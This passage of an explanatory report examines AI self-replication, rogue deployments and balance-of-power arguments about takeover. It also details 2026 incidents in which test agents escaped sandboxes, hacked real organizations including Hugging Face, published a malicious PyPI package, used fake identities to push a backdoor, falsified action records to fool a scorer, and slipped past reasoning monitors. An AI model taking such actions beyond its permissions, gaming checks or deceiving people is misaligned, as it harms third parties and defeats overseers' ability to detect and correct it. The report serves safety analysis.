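An AI also needs a reason to replicate. Air and colleagues note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as the models became more capable. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a scenario in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. An agent in that position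 might make extra copies without wanting to escape, simply because that is a good way to do its job.

A misaligned AI might also find the computers it needs inside the company that built it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. But METR also found that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, as quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*. That finding is limited to the agents of early 2026 and to cases where the company is investigating.

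### Would honest competition starve a rogue AI?

An AI that doesn't steal its computers has to pay for them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) analyzes how an AI might support itself, much as Sigil Wen's Automaton is supposed to. The AI would earn money, keep it in a cryptocurrency wallet, pay for computing, and buy more computers for copies once it had saved enough. Banks are an obstacle because an AI has no legal identity, so it would depend on suppliers that accept cryptocurrency. Because the paper analyzes feasibility and doesn't measure it, AISI's tests remain better evidence about money, though they cover only simplified tasks.

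One proposed defense is to let trustworthy AIs fill the economic niches where a rogue AI might make money. If they already do the available translation, programming and trading, a rogue AI will find less work and lower prices.

Competition could considerably slow the growth of an AI that earns its money lawfully. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $36 a day at the midpoint. Suppose the AI wants to save a month's rent, about $1,080, before it starts another copy. If it earns $100 a day more than it spends, it can save that much in 11 days. If competition reduces its profit to $4 a day, it needs nine months.

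A special program to fill profitable niches with trustworthy AIs may add little, because companies already compete for every profitable use of AI. Honest AIs also can't fill the illegal niches, and theft can be very profitable. A takeover may not even require much money, since an AI that breaks into computers instead of renting them could do without income from work such as translation. Filling niches would slow an AI that grows by lawful work, but it would not reliably stop one that steals. It also puts much of the economy in the hands of the supposedly trustworthy AIs, which helps only if they don't cooperate with the rogue one.

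### Which of these traits do human groups already have?

Several of the traits that make an AI attacker alarming are familiar from governments and organized crime.

| Trait | Well-funded human groups | A misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for the weakest point and changes its methods | Yes | Yes, and perhaps faster |
| Ignores the law | Criminals do, and so do some governments when they act abroad | Possibly |
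| Gathers money and computers | Yes, and states start with far more | Does well on simplified tests |
| Keeps going after losses | Partly, since replacing skilled people takes time | Yes, if some copies survive |
| Copies its own skills | No, although its malware can copy itself | Works in tests on easy targets |

Adaptation and resources are therefore weak reasons to think that hardening fails against AI in particular. A defense that has kept out a determined intelligence agency for years has already withstood an attacker that searches for weak points, has plenty of money and doesn't fear the local police. But few defenses are that strong. Hospitals and small companies mostly prepare for ordinary criminals, who tend to move on when a target becomes too much work.

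The main difference between an AI attacker and a human one is that the AI can copy its skill. A government that employs one brilliant hacker can't have a thousand by next week, but an equally skilled AI might be able to run a thousand copies of itself by then if it had enough computers. Human groups may soon gain this ability too, by using AI. Air and colleagues expect both criminals and state-aligned groups to be interested in self-replicating AI, for example to evade sanctions or to keep access to a network while its owners try to remove them. A group that released such an AI might be unable to recall all the copies, and its deliberate misuse would then have led to a loss of control.

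## What did the 2026 break-ins by AI models show about existing defenses?

In 2026, AI models broke into the computers of real organizations during safety tests. The testers had asked the models to hack into practice targets, not these organizations, so the break-ins were not misuse. They are the first substantial evidence of how well ordinary defenses work against an AI that picks its own targets.

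Many of the tests were versions of a game called capture the flag. The tester hides secret information, the flag, on another machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The testers wanted to measure everything the models could do, so they left out the filters that stop public versions from hacking.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed the largest case on July 21. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no internet access and no contact with the others. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for downloading software. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found they could use it to leave one another messages and reach the internet.

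Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted about 1,200 agents on this message board between July 8 and 13 (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and collected login details for internal systems. Dubach reports about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, or nearly three a minute (*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). By July 19, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

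The agents caused this damage only to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed the scorer would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

More than 90 percent of the 533 agents on the message board during the attack joined in, and Wijk and colleagues found that they knew the attack was outside their task. Some agents called it unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

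OpenAI could have caught this much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with an outage of the download service in early July did not understand what this meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and on July 8 the agents set up a new one.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. Willison, who collected the disclosures on his blog, quotes the company as saying it still did not know which language model the attacker had used. Three days later, an alert about unusual credential use led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it connected the two events. During those four days, Hugging Face could defend itself but had not identified anyone to punish.

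The independent evidence covers only part of this. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, had six days at OpenAI, which asked them to look only at events between July 7 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings in May and the later break-in at OpenAI therefore comes only from the company.

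### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search relied on an AI agent and missed one set of transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set.

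Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others of similar severity.

In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. The instructions did not list which systems were off limits.

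- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times. It also gained administrator access to another organization's system and read one person's personal information.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company too, reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. In at least one run it deleted a user's account.
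- An internal research model lost its target when the test shut that machine down on schedule. It scanned roughly 9,000 others, broke into a company's systems, and stopped when it recognized the company as real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it.

The package ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic wrote in September that PyPI had removed it within an hour. *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026), used PyPI's public log to show that PyPI had quarantined it within 18 minutes. A popular package with a similar name had about 778,000 downloads that day, so the damage could have been far greater if PyPI had responded more slowly.

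Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolation to check them. Scanning new software is a sensible precaution, but one vendor's scanner leaked its login details to the model, which used them to enter the vendor's live database.

Anthropic had reached two of the first three breached organizations by the end of July. Neither had noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

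### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately gave agents running on seven models internet access. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions against real people or organizations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the model told one maintainer, "I don’t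 think your warning is fair". When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public, also suspicious, opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

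On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. The activity had begun on July 25, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and AISI still had no monitoring designed for watching such tests in real time. AISI later admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

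Meta and Google had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Who noticed, and how quickly?

| Break-in | First to respond | Delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | At most about 5 days | Many agents' runs ended on their own; OpenAI stopped others |
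| OpenAI agents in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | 54 days from first internet access to the alert that exposed them | OpenAI stopped the tests |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | About 7 months | The model used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Up to about 3 months | The company's system stopped responding |
| Anthropic's internal model | Anthropic | Up to about 3 months | The model stopped itself |
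| Claude Mythos 5 on PyPI | PyPI | 18 minutes | PyPI removed the package; the session later timed out |
| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test | A human maintainer, then AISI | Up to 3 days | AISI stopped the tests |

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Hugging Face, PyPI and AISI detected theirs faster. The two organizations that learned of their break-ins from Anthropic did worse, at least where the break-in was more than ten days old. The comparison is rough because there are only a few cases and the median leaves out intrusions that are never detected. These two break-ins might have gone undetected too if Anthropic hadn't looked.

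PyPI, the maintainer and AISI's monitoring each caught something by examining what the AI had done. PyPI treated the package as malware, and the maintainer judged the code instead of trusting the accounts that vouched for it. It is encouraging that these actor-agnostic defenses worked against an AI. Funded programs could make them more common, since many open-source projects have nobody with time to read every proposed change carefully.

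Fixing known weaknesses would have helped against Anthropic's models, which mostly got in through gaps such as weak passwords and pages that required no login. Britain's programs and the OpenAI Foundation's grants for poorly defended organizations could pay for this ordinary security work. OpenAI's agents used several previously unknown flaws to leave their sandboxes and get into Hugging Face, so installing every available patch would not have stopped them. Finding such flaws first, as Project Glasswing tries to do, might have stopped them.

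In three of Anthropic's four cases, the company's account gives no indication that a defender ended the attack. Even in the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was preparing another package when its session timed out. The models had limited time and computing power because they were running inside a test. An AI running on its own computers could have continued.

### Would the usual safeguards have stopped them?

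OpenAI and Anthropic say that the protections on their public products would have prevented much of this. OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. It also found that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents.

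These results are plausible but probably make the defenses look better than they are, because the companies ran the tests after they knew what to look for. OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve the monitors it used in its review. Defenders would not have that advantage against a new kind of attack.

One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness, missed the PyPI attack. It concluded that nobody was being harmed because Mythos 5 had written so often that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic also relied on Claude to read the flagged transcripts in its search of 481 million. That search found the PyPI case, but Claude could have missed a less obvious one by making a similar mistake.

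Some measures that are easier to implement look promising. Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four steps of its target disappearing. A working way to end the task might also have helped with Opus 4.6, which kept asking for one. It might have helped with OpenAI's agents too, since 93 percent of the tasks they discussed on the message board in July were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

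Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The OpenAI case supports this view, because the agents got out of a sandbox the company had tested. Anthropic's four cases support it less, because the sandbox had been left open and Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all of them.

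### Were the models misaligned?

In July, Anthropic called its first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. In September, after a closer study, it called the behavior misaligned. It found that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also said that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

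The strongest evidence for the new view concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real after only 1 percent of its actions. In replays, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to say so but no more likely to stop. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that a machine was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it then looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

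Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but acted on the assumption that the organizers had included it in the exercise. In replays with nothing changed, it acted against the company about 69 percent of the time. This fell to 23 percent when Anthropic added a notice to the company's system that access was not permitted, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

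A warning notice is one of the cheapest defenses, and it worked because this model's behavior still depended on whether it had permission. It would not stop an AI that disregarded permission. Instructions can also lose their effect over a long task. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within its assigned systems, it stopped at once 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent if the reminder came three steps earlier.

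In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. METR agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, but does not appear to have published its findings yet. A separate METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's internal report, so the finding of no concealment is still Anthropic's own.

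It also does not extend to the British case. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later assessed that case too and found severe overreach and dishonesty. The model invented people and disguised its earlier activity, though it had hidden nothing in another test, so a clean record in a handful of transcripts is weak evidence of how a model would behave elsewhere. AISI cannot be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

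### Reckless agents and careful ones

All of these agents were trying to finish a test or get a good score. None is known to have sought lasting power or tried to copy itself to safety. They also drew attention to themselves. OpenAI's agents overloaded the service they depended on, Mythos 5 published its malware in a registry that security companies watch, and AISI's alarm went off because an agent used a network that monitoring systems are likely to flag. An AI planning a takeover would have good reason to avoid all three, so the detection times in the table are closer to a best case than to an estimate for such an AI.

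OpenAI's agents did practice one skill that a careful attacker would need, which was falsifying the record of their actions. They worked on ways to do this because they thought the scorer would read the record. Wijk and colleagues found successful small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Where the agents explained their reasons, they said they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. But people also use those records to work out what an agent has done, so the same methods could mislead an investigator.

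The agents also left their reasoning visible, which made both the monitoring and the later investigations much easier. Models may stop leaving it visible if they learn that people read it.

Newer models are less reckless but not reliably safe. In simulations based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This was true in the tests, so the result may overstate the danger, but Mythos 5 had wrongly written the same thing while on the real internet.

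The cases are also unlikely to be isolated. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of the OpenAI case called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Further warnings depend partly on the next such agents being as easy to notice.

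## Would many competing AI systems keep a misaligned one in check?

The AI agents that broke into real computers in 2026 were reckless and left plenty of traces, yet some of their victims noticed nothing. Human defenders might be unable to stop a more careful and more capable AI. Some supporters of diffusion expect other AI systems to stop it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, has often argued that good AIs will stop the bad ones.

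### The case for a balance of power

Buterin gave a fuller version of this argument in his reply to *AI 2027*. He expected other AIs to improve along with the misaligned one, so the strongest AI would face people aided by the second-strongest. The second-strongest AI could design vaccines, look for flaws in the power grid's software and warn officials about manipulation. It would only have to make an attack too risky to be worth trying, not defeat the strongest AI.

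Buterin therefore thinks people can adjust how much power the leading AI has over everyone else. Many people who worry about AI want a careful company to reach superintelligence first and keep others from catching up. Buterin thinks this could make people less safe, because nobody would have any countermeasures if that company's AI turned out to be misaligned. In his view, defense is unrealistic precisely when one developer is far ahead of the others. He wants diffusion to keep the others close, and he worries about hostility to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. But he doesn't think publishing a model justifies speeding up the most advanced AI, and he would rather superintelligence arrived in 30 years than in 3.

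The second-strongest AI would help little unless Buterin's three conditions for clean air and sensors also held. The first is local control of physical security. Some countries have a national police command and others have local forces, but Buterin expects AI to change security so much that governments will have to choose again. They could all depend on one supplier, such as the software company Palantir, or combine local and open-source technology. Separate police forces would do little to balance power if the same AI ran all of them.

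The second was that the leading AI cannot hack everyone's defenses at once. A rival AI that could protect a whole country is no help if the leading AI takes down its data center in the first hour. The third was that the leading AI does not dominate public discussion. If it does, the balance can end without a fight, since a government that trusts the leading AI may see no reason to pay for another.

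The second and third conditions become harder to meet as the leading AI pulls ahead, so the argument depends on how far behind the second-strongest AI is and whether that gap grows.

### How growth changes the size of a lead

In a 2024 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Buterin discussed what he calls "polytheistic AI", a world with separate AIs for countries, companies and individuals. He saw its appeal, since under earlier political theory it would clearly be better than one all-powerful AI. But he feared it would be unstable, because the same lead in time can be a small or a large advantage depending on how capabilities grow.

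If two AI systems' capabilities grow exponentially, both doubling every six months, a follower six months behind stays half as capable as the leader however powerful they become. But if the leader doubles every five months and the follower every six, then after five years the leader has doubled 12 times and the follower 10 times, so the ratio between them is four times what it was.

Growth could also be faster than exponential, for example if better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. A simple formula for this is

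capability = 1/(T − t)

where t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Nothing real reaches infinity, so growth would have to slow down before T, but the formula can describe the years leading up to it. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Capability doubles between two years and one year before T, doubles again in the next six months, and again in the next three.

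A follower half a year behind has a capability of 1/(T − t + 0.5). Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives 1 + 0.5/(T − t), which grows as t approaches T. The table shows the ratio for three leads.

| Time left before T | Leader six months ahead | Leader three months ahead | Leader one month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
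| 6 months | 2 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| A tenth of a year (about five weeks) | 6 | 3.5 | 1.83 |

A six-month lead hardly matters two years before T, but five weeks before T it makes the leader six times as capable as the other developer, even though neither has changed what it is doing.

Suppose defenders can hold out against an AI up to three times as capable as their own. If their AI is six months behind, the leader passes that limit three months before T. Halving the lag to three months delays this by only about six weeks. If better filters and more secure software raised the limit to six times, defenders with an AI six months behind would hold out about eight weeks longer. On this curve, diffusion and hardening can therefore both delay the point at which the leader passes the limit, but neither can prevent it. If growth levels off, the defenders' AI catches up about six months later, which helps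 only if the leader hasn't attacked in the meantime.

Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap. Whoever first discovers advanced nanotechnology, or a way to get a hundred times more out of the same computers, might immediately use it to find every other improvement before anyone else does.

AI developers have already made a smaller leap, and it did not give the first company a lasting lead. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The research organization Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports that the best score on its capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, versus 6 for models without this ability. But a Google model took the top score in March 2025, less than seven months after OpenAI's release. This is modest evidence against Buterin's worst case. OpenAI was selling its models, so its rivals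 could see that the method worked and what it could do, whereas a misaligned AI that made a similar discovery would have good reason to hide it.

### Is a six-month lead too long?

Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could foil any particular takeover plan, but he thinks a six-month lead is probably too large for a weaker AI to counter. The stronger AI might think of a plan that the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the best AI, even while AI was rapidly improving itself, and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. But he doubts that a company with a trustworthy AI would keep up, because he expects the extra work of making an AI safe to delay a company by more than three months.

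He also expects few rivals to be left by then. He imagines that in 2028 the leading companies and their AIs buy up their competitors, form partnerships with them or put them out of business. Better products and some political maneuvering might be enough to do this without violence. Most of the world's advanced technology would then come from one American and one Chinese developer. If their AIs made a deal, everyone else would have no say.

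Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied that building large-scale physical infrastructure would take years, and so would a takeover. He therefore said a delay of six months "seems fine". If he is right, a single company that learned to make its AI safe could do a lot of good even if it were somewhat behind. He saw this as a reason not to merge all the companies into one project.

Davidson's reply depends on how fast the leading AI's industry could grow. If factories double every year, a six-month head start gives the leader 1.4 times as many as its rival. If robots build more robots and their number doubles every two months, the same head start gives it eight times as many. Both figures assume the two sides begin with similar industries, which they might not. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI commands robots and drones from the factories of both the United States and China. Kokotajlo pointed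 out that France could secure its power grid and networks against a superintelligent hacker and still lose the war.

Lukas Finnveden, who also took part in the discussion, doubted that local AI police could stand up to a national army run by AI. He suggested balancing power within the army by having different companies supply the AI for different units. Kokotajlo thought the American government wouldn't do this because it would lose time in the race with China, officials would already believe that the leading company's AI was safe, and the AI would be very good at lobbying. These are good reasons to expect resistance late in the race. Earlier on, governments have ordinary reasons to want several suppliers, such as getting lower prices and not depending on one company, so the idea seems more achievable if they adopt it soon.

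Davidson's argument works best against a takeover that needs factories and drones. It is weaker against the political route, because companies can merge and governments can sign contracts within months. If the leading AI spent its six months getting its rivals bought or closed, the balance of power would be gone before the years of construction began.

### Which would be ready first, the attack or the defense?

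The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model that helps to separate these disagreements. They ask whether one AI or several would come to dominate the future, which they call the polarity problem. In the basic version, the first powerful AI starts preparing an attack on its rivals as soon as it can. A second AI reaches the same stage some time later and starts preparing a defense. The first AI ends up alone if

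attack time < lag + defense time

because its attack is then ready before its rival's defense. Otherwise, at least two AIs survive. The times in the following table are invented to show how the dispute between Kokotajlo and Davidson looks in this model. The lag is six months in every row.

| Kind of takeover | Attack takes | Defense takes | Defense is ready in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political maneuvering or hacking | 2 months | 1 month | Month 7 | One AI dominates |
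| War with new factories, quick defense | 36 months | 12 months | Month 18 | At least two survive |
| War with new factories, slow defense | 36 months | 36 months | Month 42 | One AI dominates |
| The same war, with half the defense built in advance | 36 months | 18 months | Month 24 | At least two survive |

Kokotajlo's fears fit the first row and Davidson's reply fits the second. The third row shows a gap in that reply. If construction is slow, it may delay the defense as well as the attack, because the second AI can't put filters in every building overnight. The last row shows how hardening could help keep a balance of power. If people install filters, sensors and verified software now, the second AI will need less time to mount a defense later, even if these measures wouldn't stop the strongest AI by themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly recommend giving defenders a head start,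 particularly by finding and repairing software flaws automatically.

They tentatively expect defense to take longer than attack, and the lag to last longer than the attack. Part of their evidence is that hacking seems to favor the attacker when both sides invest little. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. There is only a 1% chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found. The defender gains the advantage only by finding nearly all the flaws, which takes far more work.

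In one of their examples, an observer is confident that the lag will last months while attack and defense each take days, and the chance that one AI dominates is 92 percent or more. In another, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defense 3, and the chance falls to 0.3 percent. (They don't give the units for this example, but days fit.) That low figure depends on the assumption that the observer's estimates of the attack time and the lag are typically off by only about 3 days. If the estimates were typically off by 15 days for the attack and 10 for the lag, the chance would be about 25 percent. Nobody can predict these times to within a few days, so the model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for producing a probability.

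The number of rivals also matters, because the first AI must beat all of them to end up alone. If it faced five rivals, and each independently had a 30 percent chance of having its defense ready in time, it would beat all five only 17 percent of the time. It would also have to divide its resources among five attacks. But if every rival needs the same time to defend itself, an AI that can beat its closest rival can also beat all those further behind. One competitor a month behind may therefore do more to keep the balance than twenty that are a year behind. This limits the protection from diffusion, which tends to produce many followers rather than close ones.

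In a later version of the model, the AIs weigh their chances before attacking. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has reason to defend itself instead, because its attack is less likely to succeed and a rival is more likely to attack first. Having more rivals strengthens both reasons. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leading AI to attack almost every time unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty.

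The basic model conflicts with the growth argument over whether the shape of AI growth matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described two projects six months apart. Each takes nine months to get from human-level AI to an AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and another three months to reach a strong superintelligence. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower's AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive advantage. In the basic model, the shape of the growth makes no difference, because a defense that is ready in time works however capable the attacker has become. That assumption is reasonable for a correct proof or an air filter but poor for a monitoring system or an army, where the growing ratio between the two AIs' capabilities could decide the outcome.

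Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would rather have several dominant AIs than one, although they acknowledge that people could become civilian casualties of a long war between them. They assume, for illustration, that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. A single winner would then be safe only one time in ten, while about a tenth of a large population of AIs would be on humanity's side. This holds only if the AIs don't all turn out alike, and even then a tenth might not be enough to protect anyone. They also caution that their model of conflict among AIs is a poor fit for conflict between an AI and humanity. Two misaligned AIs could hold each other off indefinitely without either protecting people.

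### How close are the developers now?

The leading companies seemed close enough in November 2026 to meet Kokotajlo's three-month standard. On Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166 and Anthropic's, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores usually rise 14 points a year, so OpenAI's lead was less than two months. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts their newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, at the top of the index.

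Another index, reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, just ahead of a third company's model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Which AI leads also depends on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.2 in tests of robotics and of agents doing scientific research, but behind it in factual knowledge. Among the previous models, Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software. This is mildly encouraging for a balance of power, since the second-best AI overall may be the best at the work a defense needs.

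Open-weight models are further behind, and the size of the gap depends on who measures it and how:

- In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index.
- In hacking and other cyber skills, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for October, when the best open-weight model for this work was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.
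- *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests. The gap was four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret.

The last comparison suggests that public tests make open-weight models look better than they are, perhaps because developers can train on the questions. In Epoch's figures from May, open-weight models were 8 points and four months behind the best closed models. At the long-term trend of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would take almost seven months to close, so the best closed models may have been improving faster than that trend. If so, a fairly short lag already meant a larger difference in ability, which is the effect Buterin described.

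Diffusion through open-weight models therefore leaves most people about half a year behind the leading companies, a lead that Kokotajlo considers too large and Davidson considers tolerable. A balance also requires enough chips to run the models. A city that downloads GLM-5.3 may have enough to run a few dozen copies, while a leading company can run far more copies of a better model. Buterin supports public AI projects partly because the people who run essential infrastructure need AI they can use quickly.

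Published scores also leave out the models that companies keep to themselves. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that outsiders could not test Claude Mythos 5 independently because Anthropic did not release it to the public. It also reports that when Artificial Analysis tested the public model, Claude Fable 5, a weaker model took over on about 8 percent of the tasks, so the scores partly reflected the public model's safeguards. If a company's best internal model were three months ahead of its public one, an open-weight model that seemed seven months behind would really be ten months behind the internal model.

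Secrecy could help because, in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an AI is less likely to attack its rivals when it can't tell how capable they are. But people can't tell either, so they might keep relying on a balance of power that no longer exists.

Today's small gaps between companies are also a weak guide to the gaps that will matter most, those between much more capable systems. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the index. The companies are close now, when no AI could run a country's defenses, but the gaps could widen once AI does most of the research, because the company with the best model would also have the best researcher.

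Progress may be speeding up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. He runs Anthropic and sees its unreleased models, so he is well placed to know, but faster progress doesn't show which growth curve applies. Epoch's index doesn't show this either, because it is a scale for comparing test results, and nobody knows how much real-world power a point represents.

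A leading company could keep its lead small by waiting before it uses a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would delay such AI by about four weeks if the company kept waiting 14 days each time throughout the period of rapid growth. If only the leader waits, its followers catch up by most of the delay. If everyone waits, the lead in months stays about the same, but defenders have longer to prepare.

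Waiting alone is risky for a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic will probably end up with a lead of less than a month, too short for the long pause for safety research that CA23 believes it is planning. Amodei describes a tension between leading, which gives Anthropic more influence over its competitors' safety practices, and speeding up the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. A lead that short would undermine a plan that relies on one careful company staying in front, but it would help a balance of power as long as the company that catches up has an AI that people can trust.

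## Could the defending AIs fail or change sides?

A rival AI only a month behind the leader can't help keep a balance of power if it has the same hidden aims.

### Would separate companies build AIs with the same flaw?

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the online discussion that Kokotajlo started about Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition. Demski argued that Buterin's defenses need a world with many more independent AIs, and he wasn't sure that more companies would produce one. Even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Several AIs could then be misaligned for the same reason, which is called correlated misalignment.

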